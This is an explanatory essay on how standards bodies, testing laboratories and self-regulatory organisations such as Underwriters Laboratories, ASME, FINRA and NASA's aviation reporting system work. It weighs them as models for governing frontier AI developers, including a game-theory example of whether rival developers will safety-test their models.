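# Standards and infrastructure bodies in the governance of frontier AI

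## What standards and infrastructure bodies do, and how voluntary rules come to bind

A standards body writes agreed technical or managerial requirements through a set procedure. An infrastructure body runs something that many parties rely on, such as a test facility, a register of incidents or a service that issues digital certificates. Most bodies of both kinds are non-profits that depend on industry for money and expertise and on governments for recognition. Elevators, power saws and toys are all sold under requirements first written by standards bodies rather than legislatures. Since 2023, governments and companies have tried to build similar institutions for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of developers make these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

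That definition changes with the technology, which makes it hard to write rules around. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan an industry body under the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), the term "frontier model" was still loosely defined in September 2026, and SAFA itself would set the benchmarks for which models need assessment. A body that sets such benchmarks also decides which competitors bear the burden of assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round.

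### Six kinds of body

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in Geneva, is the best-known formal standards body. It admits one member per country. *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* (Coglianese, 2022), a teaching guide for law schools, counts more than 165 national members and 23,000 standards. The American member, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), sets rules of procedure and accredits more than 230 organisations that write standards, but writes none itself. Private standard-writing is partly an American practice; South Korea's leading standards body, for example, is a government agency. Some global bodies also hold no government mandate, and AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* gives the standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers as an influential example.

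In an industry consortium, companies that share a problem join directly, rather than through national delegations, and agree on a specification. The members of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) did this for recording where an image or video came from. A self-regulatory organisation makes rules for its own industry and also enforces them, sometimes under a government agency. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies modelled their planned authority on FINRA. OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

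Testing and certifying laboratories examine products and vouch for those that pass. Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on electrical goods, also writes standards, so one organisation can belong to more than one kind. Operators of shared infrastructure may write no rules. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, gives websites free certificates that let browsers verify and encrypt connections, and it contributes to safety by making the safe choice almost free. The last kind is the government institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing and standards centre within the Department of Commerce.

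Any of these may have a backstop regulator, a government agency that can impose binding penalties when a private body fails. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has that role for children's products. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how the commission requires tests by independent laboratories and combines them with civil and criminal penalties, import checks and a recall system.

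### From draft to certificate

At ISO, a formal standard starts as a proposal. The countries that take part in the relevant committee have three months to vote on whether the work should begin. A simple majority must agree, and at least five countries must offer experts. A working group then writes a draft, with its members acting as independent experts rather than national delegates. The parent committee revises the draft until it reaches consensus, and then every ISO member has three months to vote on it. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast oppose it. If it passes a final two-month ballot with the same thresholds, ISO publishes it as a standard.

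These thresholds let a minority block a text. If forty countries vote, eleven can stop it. Developing a standard also takes time. Training material from Standard Norge, the Norwegian standards body, allows up to 36 months for the normal path. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, contrasts this pace with that of AI, where capabilities can change within months.

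The procedures that slow standard-writing guard against capture, the bending of a rule-making body towards the interests of those it exists to restrain. ANSI requires that the process be open to all materially interested parties, that no single interest dominate it, that the committee consider written objections and that losers be able to appeal. ASTM International, one of the largest American standards bodies, requires anyone who votes against a draft to give a technical reason in writing. Coglianese raises the danger of capture for private bodies in particular, since businesses create them and control their decisions. Even without corruption, a committee might settle on a test so easy that every member passes, or one so expensive that only the largest members can afford it. 李 reports that critics already have the second worry about SAFA, fearing a barrier to entry for developers of open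 models.

What a standard requires matters as much as who wrote it. A performance standard for a water pipe might state the pressure the pipe must withstand and leave the maker free to choose the material. A design standard would prescribe copper of a certain gauge, and a stronger steel pipe would fail it. Schiff (2026) examines a related difficulty with AI standards in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, a study of more than 500 of them. Many prescribe a process, such as an impact assessment or a record of where data came from, and a company can complete the process without reaching any particular level of safety. ISO's technical reports on robustness and bias come closer to performance requirements, but they often don't set precise numerical thresholds.

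Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard. It may involve testing, in which a laboratory measures a characteristic by a specified method; inspection, which relies more on professional judgement; or an audit of records and systems. The maker can then attest to the result in a supplier's declaration of conformity, or an independent organisation can issue a certificate. Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's declaration adequate where a failure would do little harm, or where there are suitable penalties and ways to remove bad products from sale. For AI, the corresponding distinction is between a developer's own safety report and third-party evaluation, in which an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer tests the model or its developer.

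A certificate covers only what the standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose standard covers the safety of the cord but not the heating element, so the pot can pass and still be dangerous. Certificates can also become outdated, so the US Federal Communications Commission requires the private certifiers of radio equipment to take further samples from suppliers or the market, test them and report each year. A model that its developer updates every few weeks would need similar follow-up testing.

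Accreditation is the checking and approval of the organisations that carry out conformity assessment. An accreditation body examines a test laboratory's competence and independence. The accreditation body declares its own conformity to an ISO standard, and in some systems its peers also assess it. Governments can also oversee laboratories directly. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), for example, recognises and audits the private laboratories that test products for workplaces. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation or impose a fine.

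### How a voluntary standard gains force

A developer can choose whether to follow a standard until a party outside the standards body makes conformity a condition for something that party can withhold.

A customer can write a voluntary standard into a contract and withhold payment if the supplier doesn't meet it. In *Cities Service v. Derby*, a 1987 case that Coglianese recounts, the parties to an oil sale had agreed that an independent inspector would measure the cargo by published industry methods. The inspector did not follow them, and the buyer received more oil than it paid for. The court held that an inspector's finding is invalid if the inspector departs from the agreed methods, even if the parties agreed that the finding would be conclusive. Contracts can also require more than the standard does. Another American court upheld a clause that applied either the industry standard or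 the parties' own terms, whichever were stricter. A hospital or bank that buys access to an AI model could write a testing standard into its contract in the same way, though its leverage would be limited by how much its business is worth to the seller.

Governments are very large customers. A US statute of 1995 directs federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An older text of the accompanying White House circular, reproduced in NIST (2021), lists procurement and regulation as uses for these standards. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) urges governments to use such standards for AI too and to avoid technical requirements of their own. The chamber represents businesses, which would like to meet one set of rules everywhere.

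An insurer can refuse cover or charge more for it when a client does not conform to a standard. This works best where insurers can price the risk from a long record of claims, and there is hardly any such record for severe accidents with frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions insurers only in passing, among the parties that would need a realistic estimate of how many good audits the market can supply.

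Courts can give standards legal force after an injury. In 1989 the Nevada Supreme Court upheld a jury instruction to presume that an elevator's maker and owner were negligent if the elevator violated an industry safety code and the violation caused the harm. Standards can also protect makers. Kentucky and Indiana presume that a product was not defective if it met the prevailing standards, unless the plaintiff shows otherwise. In *McKinnon v. Skil* (1981), a federal appeals court let a saw manufacturer use an Underwriters Laboratories standard as some evidence of due care. But a Pennsylvania court upheld the exclusion of such evidence in a strict liability case, where the maker's care was not at issue. For AI, this protection raises some concern, because if developers wrote a lenient standard and courts accepted compliance as proof of care, liability would put less pressure on developers than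 it does now.

Legislators and agencies can turn a standard into law by citing it. The building code of Baltimore County, Maryland, requires generators to comply with the latest editions of two fire-protection standards, which it names but does not reprint. In 2008, Congress required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to adopt ASTM's toy standards as mandatory rules. ASTM's *Adoption, Reference and Use of Standards in the United States* (2016) reports that OSHA adopted the National Electrical Code by reference. It also describes looser forms of reliance, in which an agency defers to a standard unless given a reason not to or, most commonly, uses the standard as a starting point for its own rule. The private body usually keeps the copyright in a standard that a law cites, so people may have to buy the standard to read what the law requires.

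The power to keep products off the market is the strongest of these levers. American rules require makers of radio transmitters to get a certificate from an approved body. In the European Union, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially aligned with a law, is presumed to comply with that law. The EU AI Act uses this method for high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the Act relies unusually heavily on standards and codes of practice, gives industry a substantial part in shaping them, and leaves providers considerable discretion over how to implement them. Industry therefore supplies much of the content of rules that public authorities enforce, so capture by industry at the drafting stage would carry through into law.

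### Two developers and a safety test

A small example shows why even a sensible safety standard needs some binding force. Two developers each choose between testing a new model fully and skipping the tests. Each payoff combines profit, time and the harm from accidents into one figure. The figures are invented, and nobody has measured such payoffs for real companies.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
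|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 8 each | 3 for the developer, 10 for the rival |
| **Developer skips** | 10 for the developer, 3 for the rival | 5 each |

If the rival tests, the developer gets 8 by testing and 10 by skipping. If the rival skips, the developer gets 3 by testing and 5 by skipping. Skipping is better by 2 in either case, so both developers skip and get 5 each, although each would get 8 if both tested. Game theorists call this a Prisoners' Dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats responsible development as a possible case of a collective action problem, the wider class in which every company would prefer that all behave well but each has a reason not to do so itself.

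Now let a standards body publish an excellent testing standard. Every number in the table stays where it was, and both developers still skip.

A penalty can change the choice. If the penalty is P and the probability of detection is q, the expected penalty for skipping a test is q × P, and testing becomes the better choice once this exceeds 2. The penalty must therefore exceed 4 if half of skipped tests are detected, and 20 if one in ten is. A penalty of 20 is twice the largest payoff in the table, and a private body would struggle to collect that much, since a member could resign or go bankrupt first. It is often more practical to improve detection, which evaluators, auditors and incident registers provide.

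The other remedy is to make testing cheaper. Suppose a shared facility cuts the cost of testing by 3. If both developers test, each now earns 11, and one who tests alone earns 6. Even without a penalty, a developer then earns 1 more by testing than by skipping, whatever its rival does. Any saving above 2 is enough to make testing pay in this way. The saving may come from real efficiencies, such as one secure laboratory in place of two, or from a donor or government subsidy. If the two remedies are combined, a saving of 1 means the expected penalty need only exceed 1. At a detection rate of one in ten, the necessary fine then falls from above 20 to above 10.

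Developers who face the same choice repeatedly can also sustain cooperation if each tests for as long as the other does and stops for good once the other skips a test. Skipping gains a developer 2 once and loses it 3 in every later round, so cooperation holds if each developer values the next round at 40 per cent or more of the present one. But this also requires each developer to find out what the other did, and it fails if they believe that one decisive lead will settle the race.

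An industry body is weakest when companies can stay outside it or leave. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, observes that a self-regulatory body can bind its members but not a company that never joined. In the example, if the rival stays outside and skips testing, a member that tests earns 3 but could resign, skip testing too, and earn 5. The body's worst penalty is therefore roughly equal to the value of membership. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more critical of the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made by the spring of 2026, because the companies define safety, judge their own performance and interpret the results. In the example, this would mean that q is close to zero and almost no penalty would be large enough.

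Compatibility is an easier problem. Suppose the same two developers choose between two formats for labelling AI-generated images, and each earns 8 if their formats match and 3 if they differ. Once a respected body publishes one format, each expects the other to adopt it and would lose 5 by departing from it, so nobody has to inspect them. Abbott and Snidal's *International "Standards" and International Governance* builds its account of standards on this contrast between Prisoners' Dilemmas and coordination problems. A body's success with plugs or file formats is therefore weak evidence that it can make companies pay for safety. One project can involve both problems. C2PA's specification helps one company's software read another's labels, but getting companies to label their images at all is closer to the testing case.

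### Restrictions need detection too

A campaign for restrictions is organised pressure for laws, treaties or commitments that ban, pause or slow some AI development. The weakness of voluntary rules partly supports the campaign's case, because a statute reaches companies that would never join an industry body, and a court can impose penalties that no trade association could. But a statute that nobody enforces doesn't change the payoffs in the table. If a legislature bans the release of untested models or orders a pause in training, a developer who quietly carries on still gets 10 to the other's 3, as the lone skipper did, so the ban works only if q × P again exceeds 2.

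Proposals for strict rules tend to rely, for much of their detail, on the ordinary work of standards and testing bodies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) envisages national regimes that may come to require prior approval for the largest training runs, audits of data centres and independent evaluation throughout training. An international agency, similar to the IAEA, would sit above these regimes, write standards and monitor compliance.

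A standards body usually assumes that AI development will continue and sets conditions for it, whereas a campaign for a pause argues that development should stop or slow down. The two compete for the same donors, legislators' time and small pool of technical experts. One can also displace the other politically. Schiff describes companies that hurried to shape self-regulation to forestall heavier rules. In 李's account, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety body of the large developers, made a similar complaint about SAFA, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding another organisation.

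Some people support both a slowdown and a standards body. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay and mentioned his own proposal for a standards body in the same message, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The two positions are compatible because a developer who expects a ban if voluntary testing fails stands to lose more by skipping the tests than it would from any fine an industry body could impose.

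## Testing laboratories, boiler codes and securities self-regulation, from 1894

### The insurers' electrical laboratory

The World's Columbian Exposition, which opened in Chicago in May 1893, had more electrical wiring than any city of its time, some of it close to walls of jute and plaster. In 1892, fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fair. Their local associations sent for William Henry Merrill, a young engineer who inspected wiring for insurers in Boston. Merrill had already urged his employer to test electrical goods before they went on sale, but had been turned down. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organisation's authorised history, attributes the insurers' decision to cover the fair at least partly to his inspections.

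In 1894 Merrill opened a permanent laboratory above a fire patrol station, in a room also used as a hayloft. Its furniture and instruments cost $350, according to the reference article *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. The following year he and a few assistants completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. Insurers provided most of the backing, with some help from makers of electrical equipment. The insurers' national association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, soon began to contribute too. Insurers had reason to share the cost because a faulty switch on general sale could lead to claims against any of them.

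A manufacturer that wanted a listing sent a description of its device, and the laboratory replied with the number of samples it needed. Engineers then tried to make the samples fail, for example by exposing roofing to flame and artificial gales, or by heating safes and dropping them. In 1916 the average test took a month. Councils of outside experts, many of them insurance underwriters, reviewed the findings and could reject them. About half of all products passed, and the laboratory reported these to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins. It did not advise the other manufacturers on repairs, but they could read the relevant standard, change the product and pay for another test.

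A sample that a manufacturer picks for testing may be better than the goods it later ships. Merrill therefore added a label service in 1906. Inspectors visited factories and checked production against a handbook for each product, and only goods that conformed could carry the label. Manufacturers used 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923.

No general law made manufacturers apply, but insurers could charge more for a building with unlisted equipment or decline to cover it. Local codes added to the pressure. By the end of the 1890s the country had more than five national electrical standards, according to a short history by PASS National, and a joint conference met to reconcile them. The resulting National Electrical Code passed to the National Fire Protection Association, which drew on the laboratory's test results for its codes. Cities then adopted the electrical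 code as law, and a listing became the easiest way to show a city inspector that equipment was acceptable. In 1914 the laboratory, the fire protection association and the insurers' board agreed in writing that the laboratory alone would judge whether a device was suitable. A factory could still make an unlisted switch, but in many cities it would have struggled to find an electrician willing to install it.

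The laboratory separated financially from the insurers' board in 1917 and from then on relied on fees from the manufacturers whose products it judged. The board had worried about lawsuits from disappointed manufacturers, and Merrill wanted to be free of what some outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda. The laboratory charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, so a lenient verdict earned it nothing extra from that test. It also needed insurers to keep trusting its label. These protections would be weaker in a market with several laboratories, where a manufacturer that failed at one could take its next product to another.

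It is hard to say how much the laboratory reduced fires. *Engineering Progress* credits it with preventing "untold thousands" of injuries and deaths, but this boast is not a count. In 1921, 27 years after Merrill's first tests, fires still destroyed nearly $500 million of American property, and one of the laboratory's vice presidents called the national record disgraceful. The country also had many more buildings and appliances by then, so that total doesn't show that testing failed. Voluntary listing did leave gaps. When Chicago's Iroquois Theater burned in 1903, killing 602 people, its fire extinguishers were tubes of baking soda and its asbestos safety curtain contained flammable wood pulp.

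One of the laboratory's most useful products was a curve for how quickly the temperature should rise in a fire test. It became a national standard in 1920, and engineers could then rate a wall or column by how long it lasted. But such tests covered only the hazards engineers had in mind. The laboratory's first report, in March 1894, concerned an asbestos paper. Merrill correctly found that it was fireproof, and he also found it useless as electrical insulation. The work of the laboratory and its allies later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, and asbestos dust killed people who inhaled it.

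### The boiler code

Steam boilers were an older danger. More than 2,000 exploded in the United States during the 1880s, and over 100,000 were in use by 1890, which suggests that very roughly one in 500 exploded each year. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional society founded in 1880, was discussing uniform boiler tests by 1885, but no state had a legal code for boilers at the start of the twentieth century, according to ASME's *Engineering History*.

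In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, levelling the factory, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A manager at the boiler insurer Hartford Steam Boiler found no sign of careless handling and blamed a defect "that was impossible to discover". J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), a contractor's short history of the code, quotes him. If he was right, more frequent inspection would not have saved the factory, and the remedy had to include rules on how manufacturers built boilers and the pressure at which owners ran them.

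ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* recounts that the society assembled a five-person Board of Boiler Rules in 1906, and that the Massachusetts legislature endorsed the brief document the board drafted. The rules limited cast-iron systems to 25 pounds per square inch and set requirements for plugs and rivets. Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference", but with ASME's help the state overcame their resistance and in 1907 passed a law on boiler operation and inspection.

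Four years later, Edward D. Meier proposed a national code. He was president of both ASME and a boiler company, and was active in the boiler makers' trade association. He had a commercial reason to want a single code, since a company selling boilers across the country might otherwise have had to follow different rules for each state. John A. Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee. According to ASME, the volunteers who did the work came from manufacturers, boiler users, government agencies and other interested groups. In effect, the volunteers and their employers donated much of the working time spent on drafting. The first edition, dated 1914, came out in 1915 as a single book of 114 pages.

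ASME could not stop anyone from making a dangerous boiler, but states could, and over the following decades most of them wrote the code into their laws. In 1919 state and city inspectors formed a national board so that an inspector in one state could accept a boiler that a qualified colleague had examined at a factory in another. Each state that adopted the code made it more costly for manufacturers to ignore, and gave those who already followed it a reason to want the remaining states to adopt it.

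Boiler explosions became much rarer during the twentieth century, even though engineers were running boilers at higher pressures. ASME credits the code with contributing significantly to public safety. That is plausible, because the code dealt with known causes of failure and state inspectors could enforce it. But other things changed in the same decades. Many factories replaced their steam engines with electric motors powered from a central station, which left fewer boilers near workers. Steelmakers produced more reliable plate, and welding replaced rivets. Insurers also kept inspecting boilers for their own reasons.

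A falling number of explosions doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed. A better test would compare explosions per boiler in use between states that adopted the code early and states that adopted it late, since better steel was available in both groups. Even that comparison might understate the code's effect, because a manufacturer that built to the code for Massachusetts customers probably sold the same boiler elsewhere.

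### How brokers came to police themselves

A burst boiler is hard to hide, but a customer may take years to notice that a broker has cheated them. A body that polices brokers therefore has to actively look for violations.

Stock exchanges had disciplined their own members since the early nineteenth century, but many brokers traded outside the exchanges. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed these brokers to form associations that would register with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and police their members under its supervision. The industry set up the National Association of Securities Dealers the next year. Brokers could do business without joining a registered association until Congress closed that option in 1983. The association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA.

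FINRA is a private corporation funded by its members, mainly through charges based on their revenue, staff and trading. It had nearly 3,400 active member firms in 2024. It writes conduct rules, which take on the force of law once the SEC approves them, and the SEC can later change or delete them. According to *FINRA’s Sky Isn’t Falling (Just Yet)*, a commentary by the law firm Carlton Fields, FINRA also sets the examinations that brokers must pass, monitors firms' compliance and refers suspected fraud and insider trading to the SEC.

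When FINRA's staff find a violation, the firm can settle. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions April 2026* (2026) reports that Velocity Capital, a New York firm, accepted a censure and a $125,000 fine in February 2026 over its supervision of its brokers' outside business. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. A firm that contests the charges goes before a FINRA hearing panel and can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court of appeals.

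A FINRA disciplinary case can last many years. Frank Black, a North Carolina broker, spent four years in investigation and discipline at FINRA, four more waiting for the SEC to decide his appeal, and another two while FINRA and the SEC reconsidered part of the case. The sanctions were just over $70,000. This account comes from *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), a press release from the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal advocacy group that supports Black in court.

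FINRA's heaviest penalty is expulsion. Since 1983 brokerages have needed membership to operate lawfully, so an expelled firm must shut down its brokerage business.

### Whether FINRA is too lenient

A regulator funded by its members' fees might go easy on them. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerages over investors, and that whistleblowers have complained that it does little about problem brokers at the largest firms.

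FINRA's Rule 4111 is meant for firms with unusually bad records. Each year FINRA counts the complaints, disciplinary actions and similar events on the records of every firm and its brokers. It then evaluates firms above a numerical threshold more closely, and can designate those of most concern as "restricted". A restricted firm may have to set aside money in a separate account, which could be used to pay customers' unpaid arbitration awards. From June 2023 the designation was also supposed to appear on BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, to warn investors.

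Nine months later, SLCG Economic Consulting searched the BrokerCheck records of all active firms and 12,500 inactive ones and found none with the restricted-firm label, according to *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* (Rozen, 2024). SLCG counted at least 13 firms that should have had the label, using public information on customer complaints, regulatory events and links to brokers from expelled firms. SLCG has a commercial interest in the subject because it often provides expert witnesses for investors who sue brokerages, but anyone can repeat its search of the public database.

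FINRA replied that it was still evaluating firms, and declined to say whether it had designated any. FINRA's *Rule 4111 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that crossing the numerical threshold is only the first step and does not make a firm restricted. So although the 13 firms looked bad to outside observers, FINRA might have had grounds to clear some of them.

A better defence is that the rule may have worked without the label. In 2022 FINRA gave firms near the threshold one chance to dismiss brokers with bad records within 30 days, and lawyers for brokerages told Rozen that their clients had done everything they could to stay clear of it. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34* had predicted that the prospect of a deposit would change firms' behaviour. If every dangerous firm had reformed, FINRA would be right to label none. That is hard to reconcile with SLCG's 13, though, and a broker dismissed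 by one firm may find work at another. FINRA could settle much of this by publishing how many firms reached each stage of the process and why it released them from it.

Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low, and that some of the larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay several million dollars from time to time than to comply. This is the same problem as that of the two developers and the safety test. Bennett was in a good position to judge, but his claim rests on experience rather than data, and it is difficult to check because nobody outside the firms knows what full compliance would cost them.

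FINRA sometimes imposes much heavier sanctions, and some of its critics think it is far too powerful. Boustead Securities and a related firm, Sutter Securities, sued FINRA in Delaware in April 2026. They allege that FINRA told the Nasdaq exchange not to approve share offerings that Boustead was underwriting, and that the firm that processed Sutter's trades dropped Sutter after FINRA published its accusations. No hearing had taken place. If the allegations are true, FINRA can seriously damage a firm before proving anything against it.

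### Alpine Securities and the limits of private power

The longest legal fight over these powers involves Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City. In March 2022 a FINRA hearing panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money, traded without permission and charged unfair prices. FINRA ordered the firm to repay more than $2.3 million, to cease and desist from the conduct and to leave the industry. While Alpine's appeal within FINRA was pending, FINRA concluded that the firm had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times by imposing over $4 million in unreasonable charges. In April 2023 it began a faster proceeding to expel Alpine. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* sets out this history.

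Alpine had meanwhile gone to federal court. Its main argument, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel's overview *FINRA Under Fire* explains, was that FINRA's structure was unconstitutional whether FINRA was private or part of the government. If FINRA is private, Congress has given government power to a private company without enough supervision, which the private nondelegation doctrine forbids. If it is part of the government, its hearing officers are federal officers, and the Constitution does not let a private company's chief executive appoint them.

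In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted a small part of Alpine's challenge. It held that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that FINRA could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, and it blocked the expulsion until then. It left the other questions open. The judges also noted that FINRA was enforcing only its own rules against Alpine, which suggests that they might be stricter if FINRA were enforcing a federal statute. One judge would have halted the entire expedited proceeding.

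Alpine asked the Supreme Court to go further, but in June 2025 the court declined to hear the case. The Justice Department had advised against taking it, partly because Alpine had already won on the nondelegation point, as Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) explains. FINRA then changed its rules so that a fast expulsion takes effect only after SEC review.

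The remaining claims went back to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed them in 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts and found that she had no jurisdiction over the eighth. She resolved the dilemma by finding that FINRA is private and that the SEC supervises it closely enough. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules and overturn its decisions, and a firm that loses at the SEC can still go to a court of appeals. In Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, a lawyer for brokers in other cases called the SEC's review "symbolic at best", because the SEC works from a record that FINRA compiled. Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal.

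Other challenges come from brokers who argue that FINRA should have to go before a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the SEC must do so when it seeks civil penalties for fraud. Eric Smith, whom FINRA had barred for life, made the brokers' argument in the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The court rejected it in March 2026 because he had not raised it with the SEC first, but the majority said that he might otherwise have been entitled to a jury. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that in October a broker whom FINRA had penalised asked the Supreme Court to hear a similar challenge, arguing that going to the SEC first would have been "futile".

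In Smith's case, Judge Murphy wrote separately about compulsory membership. Nineteenth-century brokers chose to accept an exchange's private discipline when they joined, but since 1983 nobody has been able to work as a broker without accepting FINRA's. Murphy asked whether Congress may require people to give up a jury trial to enter a profession. He did not decide the question, and no court has.

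Under the rulings so far, Congress can let a private body draft rules, investigate its members and penalise them, provided a government agency can overrule it and can review an expulsion before the member has to stop trading. FINRA gets most of its power from compulsory membership, which also exposes it to the constitutional objection that is hardest to answer. A similar AI body could avoid that objection by keeping membership voluntary, but a developer it expelled could then continue releasing models.

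## Safety bodies in aviation, nuclear power and chemicals, from 1976

### Reporting a near miss to NASA

FINRA has to search for violations because brokers hide them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, had similar difficulty learning about honest mistakes. A pilot who strayed off course but landed safely had little reason to tell the agency that could suspend their certificate, even though the next crew that made the same mistake might hit a mountain. According to Flying's *ASRS*, the crash of TWA Flight 514 forced action on the problem because the industry had no common way to share such incidents.

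The FAA launched a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Within four months it had arranged for NASA to receive and analyse the reports, because it expected people to report more freely to an agency that could not punish them. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how NASA handles safety reports. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes what happened on a form with a strip identifying the sender. NASA's staff can use the strip to contact the sender with questions. They then time-stamp the strip and return it without keeping a copy. They also delete anything in the report that might identify the people involved before sharing what they have learned. If the hazard is urgent, they remove the identifying details and alert the FAA promptly.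 However, NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

The FAA may not use a protected report to punish anyone, but it might still hear of the same mistake from someone else. If it then finds that the pilot broke a rule, the pilot can avoid a fine or suspension by using the returned strip to prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation in an FAA enforcement case in the previous five years.

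The FAA therefore gives up some penalties in return for information it would otherwise never get. Under a similar programme run with airlines, a crew told the FAA in 2017 that they had landed on a taxiway instead of the runway. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so the crew could see only the taxiway lights. If they had kept quiet, another crew could have made the same mistake the next night.

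The FAA states that nobody has breached the confidentiality of ASRS under NASA's management, which helps explain why people keep using it. It is harder to measure how many accidents the reports prevent. A rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report. So although ASRS is good at finding hazards, the number of reports is a poor measure of how common those hazards are.

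### How the Commercial Aviation Safety Team chose its measures

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. A White House commission responded by calling for an 80 per cent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The FAA adopted this goal, measured in fatal accidents per million flight hours, with a deadline of 2007, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

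The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), founded in 1997, brought together manufacturers, airlines, unions and government agencies. Membership was voluntary, but each organisation sent senior officials who could commit it to action. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the team's method in AeroSafety World (2007).

CAST began by picking the three types of accident that killed the most people from 1987 to 1996. These were controlled flight into terrain (in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground), landing accidents and loss of control. For the first type, a team of analysts took ten well-documented accidents, reconstructed the sequence of events in each, and looked for something that could have broken the sequence at each point. They came up with 106 possible measures and scored each for effectiveness. A second team then assessed whether each measure was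 technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, quick enough, acceptable to the public and achievable without a lengthy regulatory process. The same procedure produced 192 ideas for landing accidents and 292 for loss of control. By October 2007, CAST had merged the best ideas for all three types into 65 projects, and its members had completed 40 of them.

To rank the projects, a standing group of analysts gave every past accident a severity score and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. For example, suppose the record held two accidents, with scores of 1 and 0.5. If a training course would have made the first 60 per cent less likely and the second 20 per cent less likely, it would have removed 0.7 of the 1.5 points, or 47 per cent of the risk. CAST compared each project's reduction in risk with its cost and committed money only if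 the "return on safety" was good.

CAST estimated that the whole plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years. Accidents were costing an average of $90 per flight, and the plan would cut this to $32, saving more than $670 million a year. Airlines had good reason to carry out the plan without being ordered to. But CAST had deliberately chosen measures that were cheap for what they achieved and did not need new rules, so its success is weak evidence that an industry would voluntarily adopt expensive measures.

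### How much of the fall in fatal accidents was CAST's doing

Matthews reported that the plan had reduced the risk of fatal accidents by 73 per cent by late 2007, a little short of the target. *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, gives 83 per cent and attributes the whole fall to CAST. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives the same figure for the fall in fatality risk from 1998 to 2008, but credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities as well as CAST.

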